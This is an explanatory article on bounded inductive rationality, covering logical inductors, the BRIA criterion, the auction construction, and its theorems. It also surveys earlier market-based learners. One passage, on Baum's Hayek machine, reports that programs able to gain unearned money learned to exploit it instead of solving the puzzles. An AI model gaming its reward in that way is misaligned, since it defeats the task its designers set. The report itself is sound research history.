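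Exploration lets the agent compare only the two columns of the table, although the two rows differ by far more. The agent learns what happens when it departs from its usual choice on a single unpredictable day, but not what would happen if its usual choice were different. Learners that estimate each action's value directly from past rewards can run into similar trouble in Newcomb's problem.

According to Garrabrant, the same mechanism destroys cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gains from them. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect defection.

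The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also favours taking 10 here, but here the agent can influence the prediction before it is fixed. The prediction depends on the agent's habits, which the agent also chooses over thousands of rounds.

### Using proofs instead

Eisenstat pointed out that the original choice between 5 and 10 doesn't require exploration. The definition U = A/10 makes it easy to prove that if A = 10, then U = 1. Suppose the inductor gives everything proved so far a probability of 1 and keeps its prices consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Then the price of "A = 10 and U is not 1" must be zero. As long as "A = 10" has any positive price, the expected utility of taking 10 is 1, however much money the hostile trader has.

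This works only if the agent can prove what each option would give. Eisenstat acknowledged that the example was meant to illustrate problems where the agent lacks the computing power for such proofs and has to generalise from experience. An agent under bandit feedback is usually in that position, because it has no formula for the rewards it does not see. The reply does not remove the first obstacle for such problems.

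### Ignoring what has been computed

Garrabrant's second obstacle is that an inductor-based agent cannot choose as if it had not yet learned the result of a computation. Suppose the agent knows a bit b, while a far more powerful predictor assigns equal probability to b = 0 and b = 1. Let q be the predictor's probability that the agent would take 5 if b were 0, and let the utility be (A + 100 · b · q)/1000, where A is the amount the agent takes. When b is 1, the agent can no longer change what it would have done if b were 0, so it takes 10. When b is 0, q does not affect its utility, so it also takes 10. It therefore always earns 0.01. If it took 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1, it would earn 0.005 half of the time and 0.11 the other half, or 0.0575 on average. Before learning b, the agent would want to commit to this policy. *Updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, has an agent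 choose its whole policy using the probabilities it had before its observations. A Bayesian agent can do this by going back to its prior, but an inductor's early prices are not a prior in this sense, and nobody knew how to combine the approach with uncertainty about computations.

The post *universal inductors* proposed basing an updateless theory on probabilities over infinite strings of bits. Its sequel, *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, explains why this didn't work. To consider what it would have done if a digit of π had been different, the agent needs to give non-negligible probability to a string that agrees with π for a long time and then differs. But a short program generates π, and changing a late digit makes the description longer, so a powerful universal inductor gives more probability to the true digits even if nobody has told it that the string is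 π.

### Later uses in decisions

Logical inductors remain a candidate for the beliefs of agents that deal with other programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using the probability an inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates" when an agent meets an unfamiliar program and has not yet proved what it will do. This probability improves as proofs arrive. But if the opponent's move depends on the agent's, the agent needs a probability of cooperation given each move it could make, and Garrabrant's first obstacle applies to the moves it never makes.

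Oesterheld and colleagues instead apply a criterion like that of logical induction directly to choices. Their agent chooses through an auction among hypotheses, rather than deriving its choices from market prices on sentences.

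## What does the criterion of bounded inductive rationality require?

The criterion that Oesterheld and colleagues propose has two parts. On average, an agent must not expect more reward than it gets. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must try it out and find that the rewards fall short of its predictions. Neither part refers to the best option or to the reward an untaken option would have given. Yet in problems such as the repeated bet on digits of π, the two parts together determine what the agent eventually chooses.

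### Choices, estimates and promises

In round t, the agent chooses an option c_t from the finite set on offer and gives an estimate e_t, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. It then receives the reward r_t. The theory defines no other reward for round t, so the criterion's formulas contain no rewards for options the agent didn't choose.

A hypothesis h has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends an option c_t(h) and promises a reward e_t(h) for taking it. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares hypotheses to ten people advising a chess player. One of them might recommend a knight move and tell the player to expect 0.6 points from it.

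A hypothesis can specialise by promising 0 in most rounds and more than 0 only when a certain kind of problem comes up, perhaps once in 10,000 rounds. An agent can then rely on it for those problems and on other hypotheses for the rest.

### No overestimation

The agent's cumulative overestimation after T rounds is

L_T = (e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T).

The agent "does not overestimate" if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a round after which its average overestimation per round, L_T/T, never exceeds ε. This condition rules out an agent that estimates 0.6 in every round and earns 0.5 on average, because its average overestimation stays at 0.1. It allows total overestimation to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

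The estimates don't have to be accurate in individual rounds, and they may be too low even on average. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, so this requirement alone doesn't improve the agent's choices. It matters because the other part of the criterion forces the estimates up.

### Tests and records

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if e_t(h) > e_t. Oesterheld and colleagues also call this the agent rejecting the hypothesis. If it happens in only finitely many rounds, the criterion requires nothing further for that hypothesis. The agent may already be following the hypothesis, or the hypothesis may accurately promise a low reward. Suppose the agent can choose between rewards of 1/3 and 2/3 and expects to get 2/3. It never has to test a hypothesis that recommends the 1/3 option and promises 1/3.

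If a hypothesis h outpromises the agent infinitely often, the agent needs evidence against h. A test set M for h is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option h recommended, i.e. c_t = c_t(h) for every t in M. One round can test several hypotheses if they recommend the same option.

Testing requires action because the agent sees only the reward of the option it took. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of someone who hears that they should exercise more. If they ignore the advice, they will never find out whether it was right. By contrast, anyone can ignore a forecaster's predictions and still check them later. A logical inductor can therefore test a new trader by giving it a tiny budget, which hardly affects the prices. An agent cannot follow a recommendation to a tiny degree, so it has to make some disastrous choices to test a hypothesis that gives disastrous advice.

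The record of h after T rounds is the sum, over all test rounds up to T, of the reward minus the promise:

l_T = Σ (r_t − e_t(h)), for t in M and t ≤ T.

A hypothesis that promises 0.7 and leads to rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 in two tests has a record of −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The record compares these rewards only with the hypothesis's own promises, so accurate promises about a poor option earn as good a record as accurate promises about an excellent one. Rewards are never negative, so a round in which the promise is 0 can't lower the record. The agent therefore can't discredit a specialised hypothesis by testing it outside its speciality.

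### Coverage

Let B be the set of rounds in which h outpromises the agent. The agent covers h with test set M if B is finite or if h's record l_T goes to minus infinity as T runs through B. In other words, for any number K, there is a round after which the agent rejects h only when h's record is below −K.

Since rewards and promises lie between 0 and 1, each test lowers the record by at most 1. Reaching −K takes at least K tests, so an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis must keep testing it forever, but the tests can become rare. Suppose a hypothesis always promises 1 and always leads to a reward of 0, and the agent tests it in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The record is −100 after 10,000 rounds and −1,000 after a million, while the share of rounds spent on tests falls from 1% to 0.1%.

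The agent therefore never stops making bad choices, although their frequency tends to zero. Oesterheld illustrates this with an agent that must name a price each day for a bet on a coin toss. A logical inductor's prices would converge to the right value. An agent that meets the criterion instead names every available price infinitely often, because it must keep testing hypotheses that predict a high reward for each one. In the long run, though, it names one particular price in almost every round.

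For the agent to keep rejecting a hypothesis, the hypothesis's total record must fall without limit, though its average shortfall per test may shrink to zero. If a hypothesis falls short of its promise by 1/k in its k-th test, the total shortfall grows like the logarithm of k, and the agent may go on rejecting it. If it falls short by 1/k², the total never exceeds 1.65, however many tests the agent makes. The agent must then eventually stop rejecting the hypothesis by raising its own estimate to at least the promised reward. The ban on overestimation then requires the agent to earn that much on average.

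An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a class of hypotheses h₁, h₂, … if it does not overestimate and covers each hypothesis hᵢ with some test set Mᵢ. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the test sets as part of the agent, so in every round the agent also lists the hypotheses it is testing.

Two trivial agents show why the definition needs both parts. An agent that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis without testing any, because none can outpromise it, but it overestimates unless its average reward tends to 1. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but it fails to cover a hypothesis that outpromises it in every round by correctly promising a sure reward of 0.1.

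The definition also excludes the agent in Garrabrant's example that takes a five-dollar bill forever when it could take a ten. If the rewards are 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis is "take the ten, and expect 1". An agent that never takes the ten never tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent must estimate 1 but earns only 0.5, so it overestimates. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a note based on discussions with Sam Eisenstat, credits Oesterheld with solving the problem that agents do not observe the outcomes of actions they don't take. It adds that the solution covers only decisions one step at a time.

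### The digit bets, one requirement at a time

In the repeated bet on π, the agent chooses in round t between the 2^t-th binary digit of π and a sure reward x_t. If the agent cannot predict these digits and half of them are 1s, it ought to learn to take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x_t is above 1/2.

If the agent only had to avoid overestimating, it could take the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which are right on average. It could also take the sure reward every time and estimate it at x_(t−1), the amount offered in the previous round. Successive errors would then cancel, so the total overestimation would never exceed 1. Any pattern of choices would meet this requirement if the estimates were low enough.

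Suppose that the agent must also cover the hypothesis "take x_t, and expect x_t". This hypothesis doesn't identify when x_t is the better choice, but the reward it promises is always the reward received. Its record is therefore 0 on every test set, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least x_t. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must in the long run be at least the average of the sure rewards.

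An agent can satisfy both requirements and still choose poorly. If x_t alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that always takes the sure reward averages 0.5 and satisfies both. So does one that always takes the digit and estimates its reward as x_t, since its rewards and its estimates both average 0.5.

Each remaining hypothesis recommends taking the digit and estimates the reward at 1/2 − ε, with a smaller margin ε for each successive hypothesis in the series. If the agent rejects one of them infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often. The reward in these tests averages 1/2, so the record rises by about ε per test. With ε = 0.01, the record would be about 10,000 after a million tests, give or take a few hundred if the digits behave like coin tosses. Because the record cannot go to minus infinity, the agent must estimate at least 1/2 − ε in every round from some round on. This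 holds for arbitrarily small ε, so the agent's estimates cannot stay below 1/2 by any fixed amount.

The margin is necessary. If a hypothesis promised exactly 1/2, its record would drift up and down like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses, which eventually fall below any given level. The agent could reject the hypothesis only at these low points and still cover it.

The argument also assumes that the choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits. By testing the hypothesis only in rounds where the digit is 0, an agent could lower the hypothesis's record by nearly 1/2 each time, but it would have to predict the digits to do so.

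In the long run, then, the agent must estimate at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t, and its average reward must match these estimates. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn this much only by taking the better option in almost every round, except where x_t is so close to 1/2 that the choice hardly matters. The table below gives the lowest average reward that each set of requirements permits when x_t alternates between 0.4 and 0.6.

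| Requirements | Estimate in the long run | Lowest average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No overestimation | anything low enough | 0.45 |
| Also cover "take x_t, and expect x_t" | at least x_t | 0.50 |
| Also cover "take the digit, and expect 1/2 − ε" for ever smaller ε | at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t | 0.55 |

The agent has to match the highest credible promise in each round, so it in effect compares the digit with the sure reward, even though none of these hypotheses includes that comparison.

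### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The same reasoning applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where an agent receives 1/2 if it takes a₀ and 0 if it takes a₁. The rules say that a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀, but the agent never receives that reward, so it makes no difference to the criterion.

The hypothesis "take a₀, and expect 1/2" predicts the reward exactly, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must estimate at least 1/2 from some round on. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then receive an average reward of at least 1/2 in the long run. Only a₀ gives the agent any reward, so the share of rounds in which it takes a₀ must tend to 1.

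A rival hypothesis, "take a₁, and expect 1", looks attractive if one reasons that the agent is about to take a₀. It promises more than the agent expects whenever the agent's estimate is 1/2, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields a reward of 0, because the agent's program chooses a₁ in that round. If the agent tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on, then after a million rounds it has run 1,000 tests, the hypothesis has a record of −1,000, and the agent's average reward is 0.4995. An estimate of 1/2 is then too high by only 0.0005 per round, and this excess tends to zero as the rounds continue.

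The agent can test some hypotheses without changing its choices. The hypothesis "take a₀, and expect 0.51" also outpromises the agent, but the agent already takes a₀ in nearly every round. All those rounds can count as tests, and each lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.01.

A deterministic agent can therefore meet the criterion in this problem, although its regret is high.

### Why a good track record is not enough

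In a simpler theory without promises, the agent would try out rules and increasingly follow those that led to high rewards. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called the corresponding principle for animals the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if it brought satisfaction, and less likely if it brought discomfort. For example, a cat that escapes a box and reaches food by turning a button will turn the button sooner next time.

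The law is appealing for agents whose environment may predict them because it uses only rewards they have received. For this reason, *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) applied it to repeated Newcomb-like problems. But the law concerns situations that recur, with "other things being equal". Thorndike thought that an animal in a new situation may respond as it would to a similar one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, the options may differ in every round, and nothing determines which rounds are similar. They therefore consider applying the law to general rules for choosing rather than to single responses.

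Testing different rules on different problems can mislead an agent. This can happen to the agent that picks its reward from a list of numbers and compares two rules. The first rule takes the largest number, and the second takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2.

Suppose the list is {0.2, 0.4} in odd rounds and {0.6, 0.9} in even rounds, and that the agent tests the largest-number rule only in odd rounds and the other rule only in even rounds. The largest-number rule averages 0.4 in its tests and the other rule 0.6, so the law of effect favours the other rule. Over all rounds, however, the largest-number rule would average 0.65 and the other rule 0.5, and more tests on the same schedule would never correct the mistake.

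Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, prove a general version of this point. They study how to judge one policy from data generated by another, as an internet company might want to do before changing how it selects advertisements. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, 0 and 1, and two options, also numbered 0 and 1. The existing policy takes option 0 in situation 0, for a reward of 0, and option 1 in situation 1, for a reward of 1. The new policy would take the other option in each situation. Its reward would always be 0 in one possible world and always be 1 in another. The existing policy produces the same data in both worlds, even though it takes each option half of the time, so no amount of that data can show which world is actual.

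They also prove that the data can suffice if the choice of what to try does not depend on the current situation. The old policy could alternate between the options instead of randomising. With two options, each tried 5,000 times over 10,000 rounds, their bound puts the estimated value of any one policy within about 0.15 of its true value with 95% probability. But this result requires each round's situation and rewards to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Without that assumption, every fixed schedule of tests can fail, because the problems may vary in step with the schedule, as the lists of numbers did with odd and even rounds.

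### How promises correct for biased tests

With promises, the agent no longer has to compare rewards from different kinds of rounds. In the example with the lists, suppose the largest-number rule promises the largest number, which is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. The rule's record is 0 even if the agent tests it only in odd rounds. If the agent takes the 0.6 in even rounds and estimates 0.6, the rule outpromises it in all of those rounds while its record stays at 0, so the agent does not cover the rule. If the agent takes the 0.6 but estimates 0.9, it overestimates by 0.3 in every even round. To meet the criterion, the agent must take the 0.9 in almost all even rounds.

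The criterion also keeps the agent from staying ignorant in Langford and colleagues' problem. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the opposite of what the agent has been doing and promises a reward of 1. An agent that never follows the hypothesis has no evidence against it and can reject it only finitely often. The agent therefore has to test it, and the tests show which world the agent is in. If they yield a reward of 0, the hypothesis's record falls and the agent may keep its old policy, but if they yield 1, the agent must raise its estimate to 1 and change its choices to match.

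Biased tests can still lead the agent to reject a hypothesis whose promises hold only in some rounds. Suppose a hypothesis always promises 0.9, but following it yields 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.5 in even rounds. The agent may test it only in even rounds, where each test lowers its record by 0.4, and then reject it in odd rounds too. This does no harm if the class also contains a specialised hypothesis that gives the same advice but promises 0.9 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. That hypothesis has a record of at least 0 on every test set, so the agent has to match its promise. Protection against biased tests therefore depends on a rich enough class of hypotheses.

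Choosing the tests by coin toss would also remove the bias, but only if the coin were independent of the problems and their rewards, so Oesterheld and colleagues do not rely on it. An environment that could predict the coin could offer the smaller numbers whenever the agent was about to test the largest-number rule. If a hypothesis always earns at least what it promises, the agent can judge it without a coin, because no choice of test rounds can give the hypothesis a negative record. When rewards are uncertain, as with the digits of π, the tests must be unrelated to the rewards, but an agent that cannot predict the digits meets this condition without randomising.

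## How is an agent that meets the criterion built, and what does it cost to run?

An agent can avoid overestimating its rewards and cover every hypothesis by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues use this construction to show that an agent with limited computation can be a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA). The auction takes only slightly more computing time per round than the hypotheses, but the agent may need a very large number of rounds before it tests a good hypothesis.

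### The auction

The agent lists its hypotheses as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. For each hypothesis it keeps a number, called the hypothesis's wealth, which starts at 0. Each round has four steps.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the highest bid as its own estimate. It can break ties in any way.
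3. The highest bidder pays its bid and keeps the reward.
4. Every hypothesis hᵢ receives an allowance A(n, i), where n is the number of the round.

The payment in step 3 goes to nobody. A hypothesis that earns less than it bids loses wealth and may have to bid less next time, however much it promises.

Without the allowance, a hypothesis that had lost its wealth might never win again. The allowances must meet two conditions. Each hypothesis must receive an infinite amount over all rounds, so that it can always recover, but the average amount handed out per round to all hypotheses together must approach zero. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example A(n, i) = 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which satisfies the first condition. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64, so the agent hands out about 1.64/n in round n, which satisfies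 the second.

They chose this type of auction for its simplicity. One in which the winner pays the second-highest bid would also do.

### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other always gives 0. Hypothesis 1 recommends the first option and promises 0.5. Hypothesis 2 recommends the second and promises 1. In round 1 neither has any wealth, so both bid 0. Suppose hypothesis 1 wins the tie. It pays nothing, earns 0.5 and receives an allowance of 1. From then on it can afford to bid 0.5, and whenever it wins, it earns back what it pays. Hypothesis 2 receives a quarter as much allowance.

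| Round | Bid of hypothesis 1 | Bid of hypothesis 2 | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.5 |

In round 5, hypothesis 2 wins, pays all its wealth and earns nothing. It then has to save up more than 0.5 again from shrinking allowances. It next wins in rounds 34, 249 and 1,837, each about 7.4 times the one before. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n has to grow by 2 between wins, and it grows like the logarithm of n, so n has to grow by a factor of about e².

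After 10,000 rounds, the agent has followed the bad advice four times and has an average reward of 0.4998. Each test lowers the record of hypothesis 2 (its rewards minus its promises) by 1. The record therefore goes to minus infinity, but it takes about 300 million rounds to reach −10.

### Why the auction meets both requirements

A hypothesis never pays more than it has, and rewards and allowances are never negative, so no hypothesis ever has negative wealth. The wealth of all the hypotheses together equals the allowances they have received, plus the rewards, minus the winning bids. The winning bids are also the agent's estimates. The agent's total overestimation is therefore

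L_T = total allowance − total wealth ≤ total allowance.

The total allowance divided by T tends to zero, so the average overestimation cannot stay above any positive margin.

To show coverage, suppose the agent rejects hypothesis hᵢ in some round, meaning hᵢ promises more than the agent's estimate. The estimate is the highest bid, so hᵢ must have bid less than it promised. It does this only when its wealth is below its promise, and hence below 1.

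Let the test set for hᵢ be the rounds it has won. In each of them it paid at most its promise, so apart from the allowance, its wealth changed by at least the reward minus the promise. Adding up these changes gives

wealth ≥ total allowance of hᵢ + record of hᵢ.

Whenever the agent rejects hᵢ, the record is therefore less than 1 minus the total allowance of hᵢ. That allowance grows without limit, so the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects hᵢ, as coverage requires. Oesterheld and colleagues write the relation between wealth and record as an equation, which would be exact if winners always paid their full promises. Winners with little wealth pay less, so the relation is an inequality, which is enough for the proof.

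In the example, hypothesis 2 has received about 2.45 in allowances by round 10,000. Its record must be below 1 − 2.45 = −1.45, and it is −4.

Neither half of the proof depends on how the environment sets the rewards, so the guarantee holds even if the environment runs the agent's program in advance.

### The price of a small allowance

With allowances of 1/(n·i²), hypotheses far down the list take a very long time to accumulate enough for a substantial bid. Hypothesis 10 receives a hundredth as much as hypothesis 1. For it to bid 0.5 from its allowance alone, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n must reach 50, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, that is about 90,000 years.

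Allowances of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfy both conditions and shrink more slowly. Hypothesis 10 can then bid 0.5 after about 660 rounds, but bad hypotheses also recover faster. In the example with two hypotheses, the agent would follow the bad advice almost 100 times in 10,000 rounds instead of four times. The bound on overestimation is also weaker, because the agent hands out more allowance in total.

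| | Allowance 1/(n·i²) | Allowance 1/(√n·i²) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds before hypothesis 10 can bid 0.5 | 3 × 10²¹ | 660 |
| Bound on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds | 0.0016 | 0.033 |
| Bound after a million rounds | 0.00002 | 0.0033 |

A hypothesis can gain wealth sooner if it wins while the other bids are low. Suppose hypothesis 10 has a wealth of 0.02 and no other hypothesis bids more than 0.01. Hypothesis 10 can then win, and if its advice earns 0.9, it can bid much more in the next round. A hypothesis that specialises in problems on which the others bid little may therefore need only a tiny allowance.

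A good hypothesis's position on the list matters a great deal when it competes with adequate ones. If the list contains all programs in order of length, a 100-bit program comes at about position 10³⁰. Even with the more generous allowance, it would need more than 10¹¹⁸ rounds to accumulate 0.5. The order of the list therefore works much like a prior probability in Bayesian learning, and the agent's designer has to choose it.

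### Computing time

The agent can run only finitely many hypotheses in each round, even though the auction includes infinitely many. A hypothesis with no wealth can only bid 0, so the agent can ignore it until it receives its first allowance. In round n, for example, the agent can give hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) only if i < n. The proof still works with a late start, because each hypothesis's remaining allowances add up to infinity and finitely many early rejections don't affect coverage.

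Oesterheld and colleagues' Theorem 1 states how much time this takes. Suppose that a program can list the hypotheses, that each runs in time O(g(t)), and that g grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t. Then for any such list there is a BRIA that runs in time

O(g(t) · q(t)),

where q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as the agent can calculate it in time O(g(t)).

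The time needed in round t is at most the number of active hypotheses, times the largest of their constants C, times g(t), plus a small amount of time to compare bids and update wealth. The agent only has to admit new hypotheses slowly enough to keep the number of active hypotheses times the largest C below q(t). If q(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, that product stays below about 20 in round one million and about 30 in round one billion.

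The auction only has to find the largest number in a finite list, so it avoids both a logical inductor's search for prices and AIXItl's search for proofs.

Keeping the computation per round low means the agent needs more rounds to consider the same number of hypotheses. An agent that admits its k-th hypothesis in round 2^k considers only about 20 hypotheses in its first million rounds.

### Why the agent must be slower than its hypotheses

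Theorem 2 shows that some extra time is unavoidable. Suppose a BRIA runs in time O(g(t)) and covers all hypotheses that run in time O(g(t)). Then one of these hypotheses can run the agent's own program in every round and recommend an option that the agent does not take. This hypothesis promises 1 whenever there are at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, and 0 in all other rounds.

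If there are infinitely many rounds of the first kind, the hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often. The agent never tests it in those rounds, because the hypothesis always recommends an option the agent doesn't choose. Tests in the other rounds cannot lower the hypothesis's record, because its promise there is 0. So the record never falls below 0, and the agent therefore doesn't cover the hypothesis. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is a BRIA.

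The theorem has to assume that the agent's estimate is below 1 infinitely often, because an agent that always receives 1 can meet the criterion just by always estimating 1.

This argument doesn't apply to the auction because the auction takes slightly too long for any hypothesis in the class to simulate it in every round. If the class contains all computable hypotheses, with no time limit, it includes a hypothesis that contradicts any given computable agent. So, outside the trivial case, no computer program can be a BRIA for this class. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this class because no program can list exactly those programs that always produce an answer.

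### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this method of proof, called diagonalisation, in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Putnam required the machine to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, and he proved that no machine can do both.

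*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating the probabilities it gives to the two symbols in each round and choosing a symbol with a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2.

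For example, a simple predictor sets the probability of a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of symbols so far + 2). It starts at 1/2, a tie, so we can choose a 1. The probability of another 1 rises to 2/3, so we choose the less likely symbol, 0, which brings the probability back to 1/2. Always choosing 1 in a tie gives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a simple alternating pattern that this predictor never learns.

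One form of Solomonoff's ideal prediction method takes a weighted average of all computable predictors. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual symbol, the average's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. But Sterkenburg points out that this average is not computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses Putnam's argument to show that approximating it doesn't help, because every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence.

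Putnam thought that scientists do better by always accepting the first proposed hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone proposes it, scientists who do this will eventually accept it for good. Sterkenburg replies that this is only a framework until someone specifies which hypotheses will be proposed, and that the same is true of Bayesian methods. No specific method meets both of Putnam's conditions.

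The auction is also a framework that needs a list of hypotheses. It can be computable because its guarantee covers only that list.

### Earlier learners built on auctions

Machine learning researchers had used internal auctions since the 1980s, mainly to learn chains of actions in which only the last step brings a reward. John Holland's bucket brigade does this with rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". In Holland (1985), *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, each rule has a strength, which corresponds to wealth, and bids a fraction of it. More specific rules bid a larger fraction. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that set up the situation it acted in, which rewards useful early steps. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, no other bidder receives the payment, because only the present round counts.

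Credit moves back one step each time the whole chain repeats, so a rule that acts n steps before the reward receives credit only after about n repetitions. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as "going home". This general rule receives part of the final reward and can pass credit to the rule that started the plan the next time that rule acts.

In an early application, Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* reports, David Goldberg trained a system of 60 rules to control a simulated gas pipeline effectively in about 1,000 simulated days. But Holland's full system proved difficult to use, and Stewart Wilson developed simpler versions. In Wilson's 1995 system, XCS, a rule survives by predicting its reward accurately, even if the reward is low. Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion likewise tests a hypothesis by comparing its rewards with its promises.

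Eric Baum's Hayek machine comes closer to the BRIA auction. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each small program estimates the value of the state it would bring about and bids the smaller of that estimate and its wealth. The winner pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward and the next winning bid. Successful programs create mutated copies of themselves, and unprofitable ones disappear.

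Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle in which it had to rearrange coloured blocks on three stacks until one of them matched a fourth. It received a reward only for a complete solution. The machine learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods solved stacks of eight at most. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 commercial sliding puzzles.

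Baum and Durdanovic found that when the machine chose winners at random, with probabilities proportional to their bids, it never solved problems with more than six blocks. They also found that programs that could gain money without earning it from the environment learned to exploit this instead of solving the puzzles. The allowances in the BRIA auction are also unearned money, so their average per round has to go to zero.

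Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber had trouble reproducing these results when they rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Their system reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 problems when they installed five rules known to solve the block puzzle, but it typically got stuck at a height of five when it had to find the rules itself. New programs probably disrupted working solutions, because each newcomer automatically outbid the others. The BRIA auction avoids this by making newcomers save up their allowances, which also delays the good ones.

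Kwee and colleagues succeeded with a small maze in which two places looked the same but required opposite moves. They gave the system one bit of memory, and after about 1,000 attempts it had learned to use it to record which side it came from before it reached the ambiguous place.

None of these systems came with a proof that its market leads to good decisions. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gives one for an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. If each program bids the total reward expected if it acts now and the best programs act afterwards, the highest bidders make the best decisions and no program can gain by bidding differently. But the proof doesn't guarantee that learning programs will reach this equilibrium. A BRIA has a guarantee about learning, but it covers only one decision at a time. *Market-based Architectures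 in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places both kinds of system in a single family and proposes markets in which programs trade separate parts of the world's state, so that no program has to value the whole state.

### Markets of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies Baum's idea to language models. All the agents use the same model, but each has its own instructions for when to bid and what to do if it wins. Each agent's bid is fixed, and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Corrected versions replace agents that run out of money, and rich agents produce variants of themselves.

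On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, each limited to short outputs, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. The average over runs was 43.9%, while the same model working alone without that limit scored 51.9%, so the population did not reliably beat the single model.

On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with access to all the tools. Removing the auction lowered the system's average to 48.0%, while removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it to 26.0%. In this test, finding new candidates mattered more than how the system chose among them.

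Qi and colleagues set each new agent's bid slightly above its rivals' bids the first time it is eligible to act, which guarantees it one early test. A hypothesis in the BRIA auction may wait 10²¹ rounds for its first test. But an agent that goes bankrupt after a few unlucky results is removed, and the system doesn't guarantee that the same instructions will be tested again. The BRIA auction never removes a hypothesis, so one that failed early can still win later.

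## What rewards does the criterion guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), whether or not it runs an auction, earns in the long run at least as much as it would from options with a guaranteed reward, from lotteries, or from options whose rewards are fixed in advance but too hard to predict. Each proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises no more reward than the option yields.

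### Guaranteed rewards and Dutch books

Theorem 3 applies to an agent that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses. Suppose every round offers an option a_t that gives a reward of at least L_t if the agent takes it, and efficient programs can identify a_t and calculate L_t. Then, on average in the limit, the agent earns at least L_t.

The proof generalises the argument about the sure amount in the digit bets. An agent that follows the hypothesis "take a_t, and expect L_t" always receives at least L_t. From some round on, the agent must therefore estimate at least L_t, and its long-run average reward must be at least the average of L_t. Both a_t and L_t may change from round to round.

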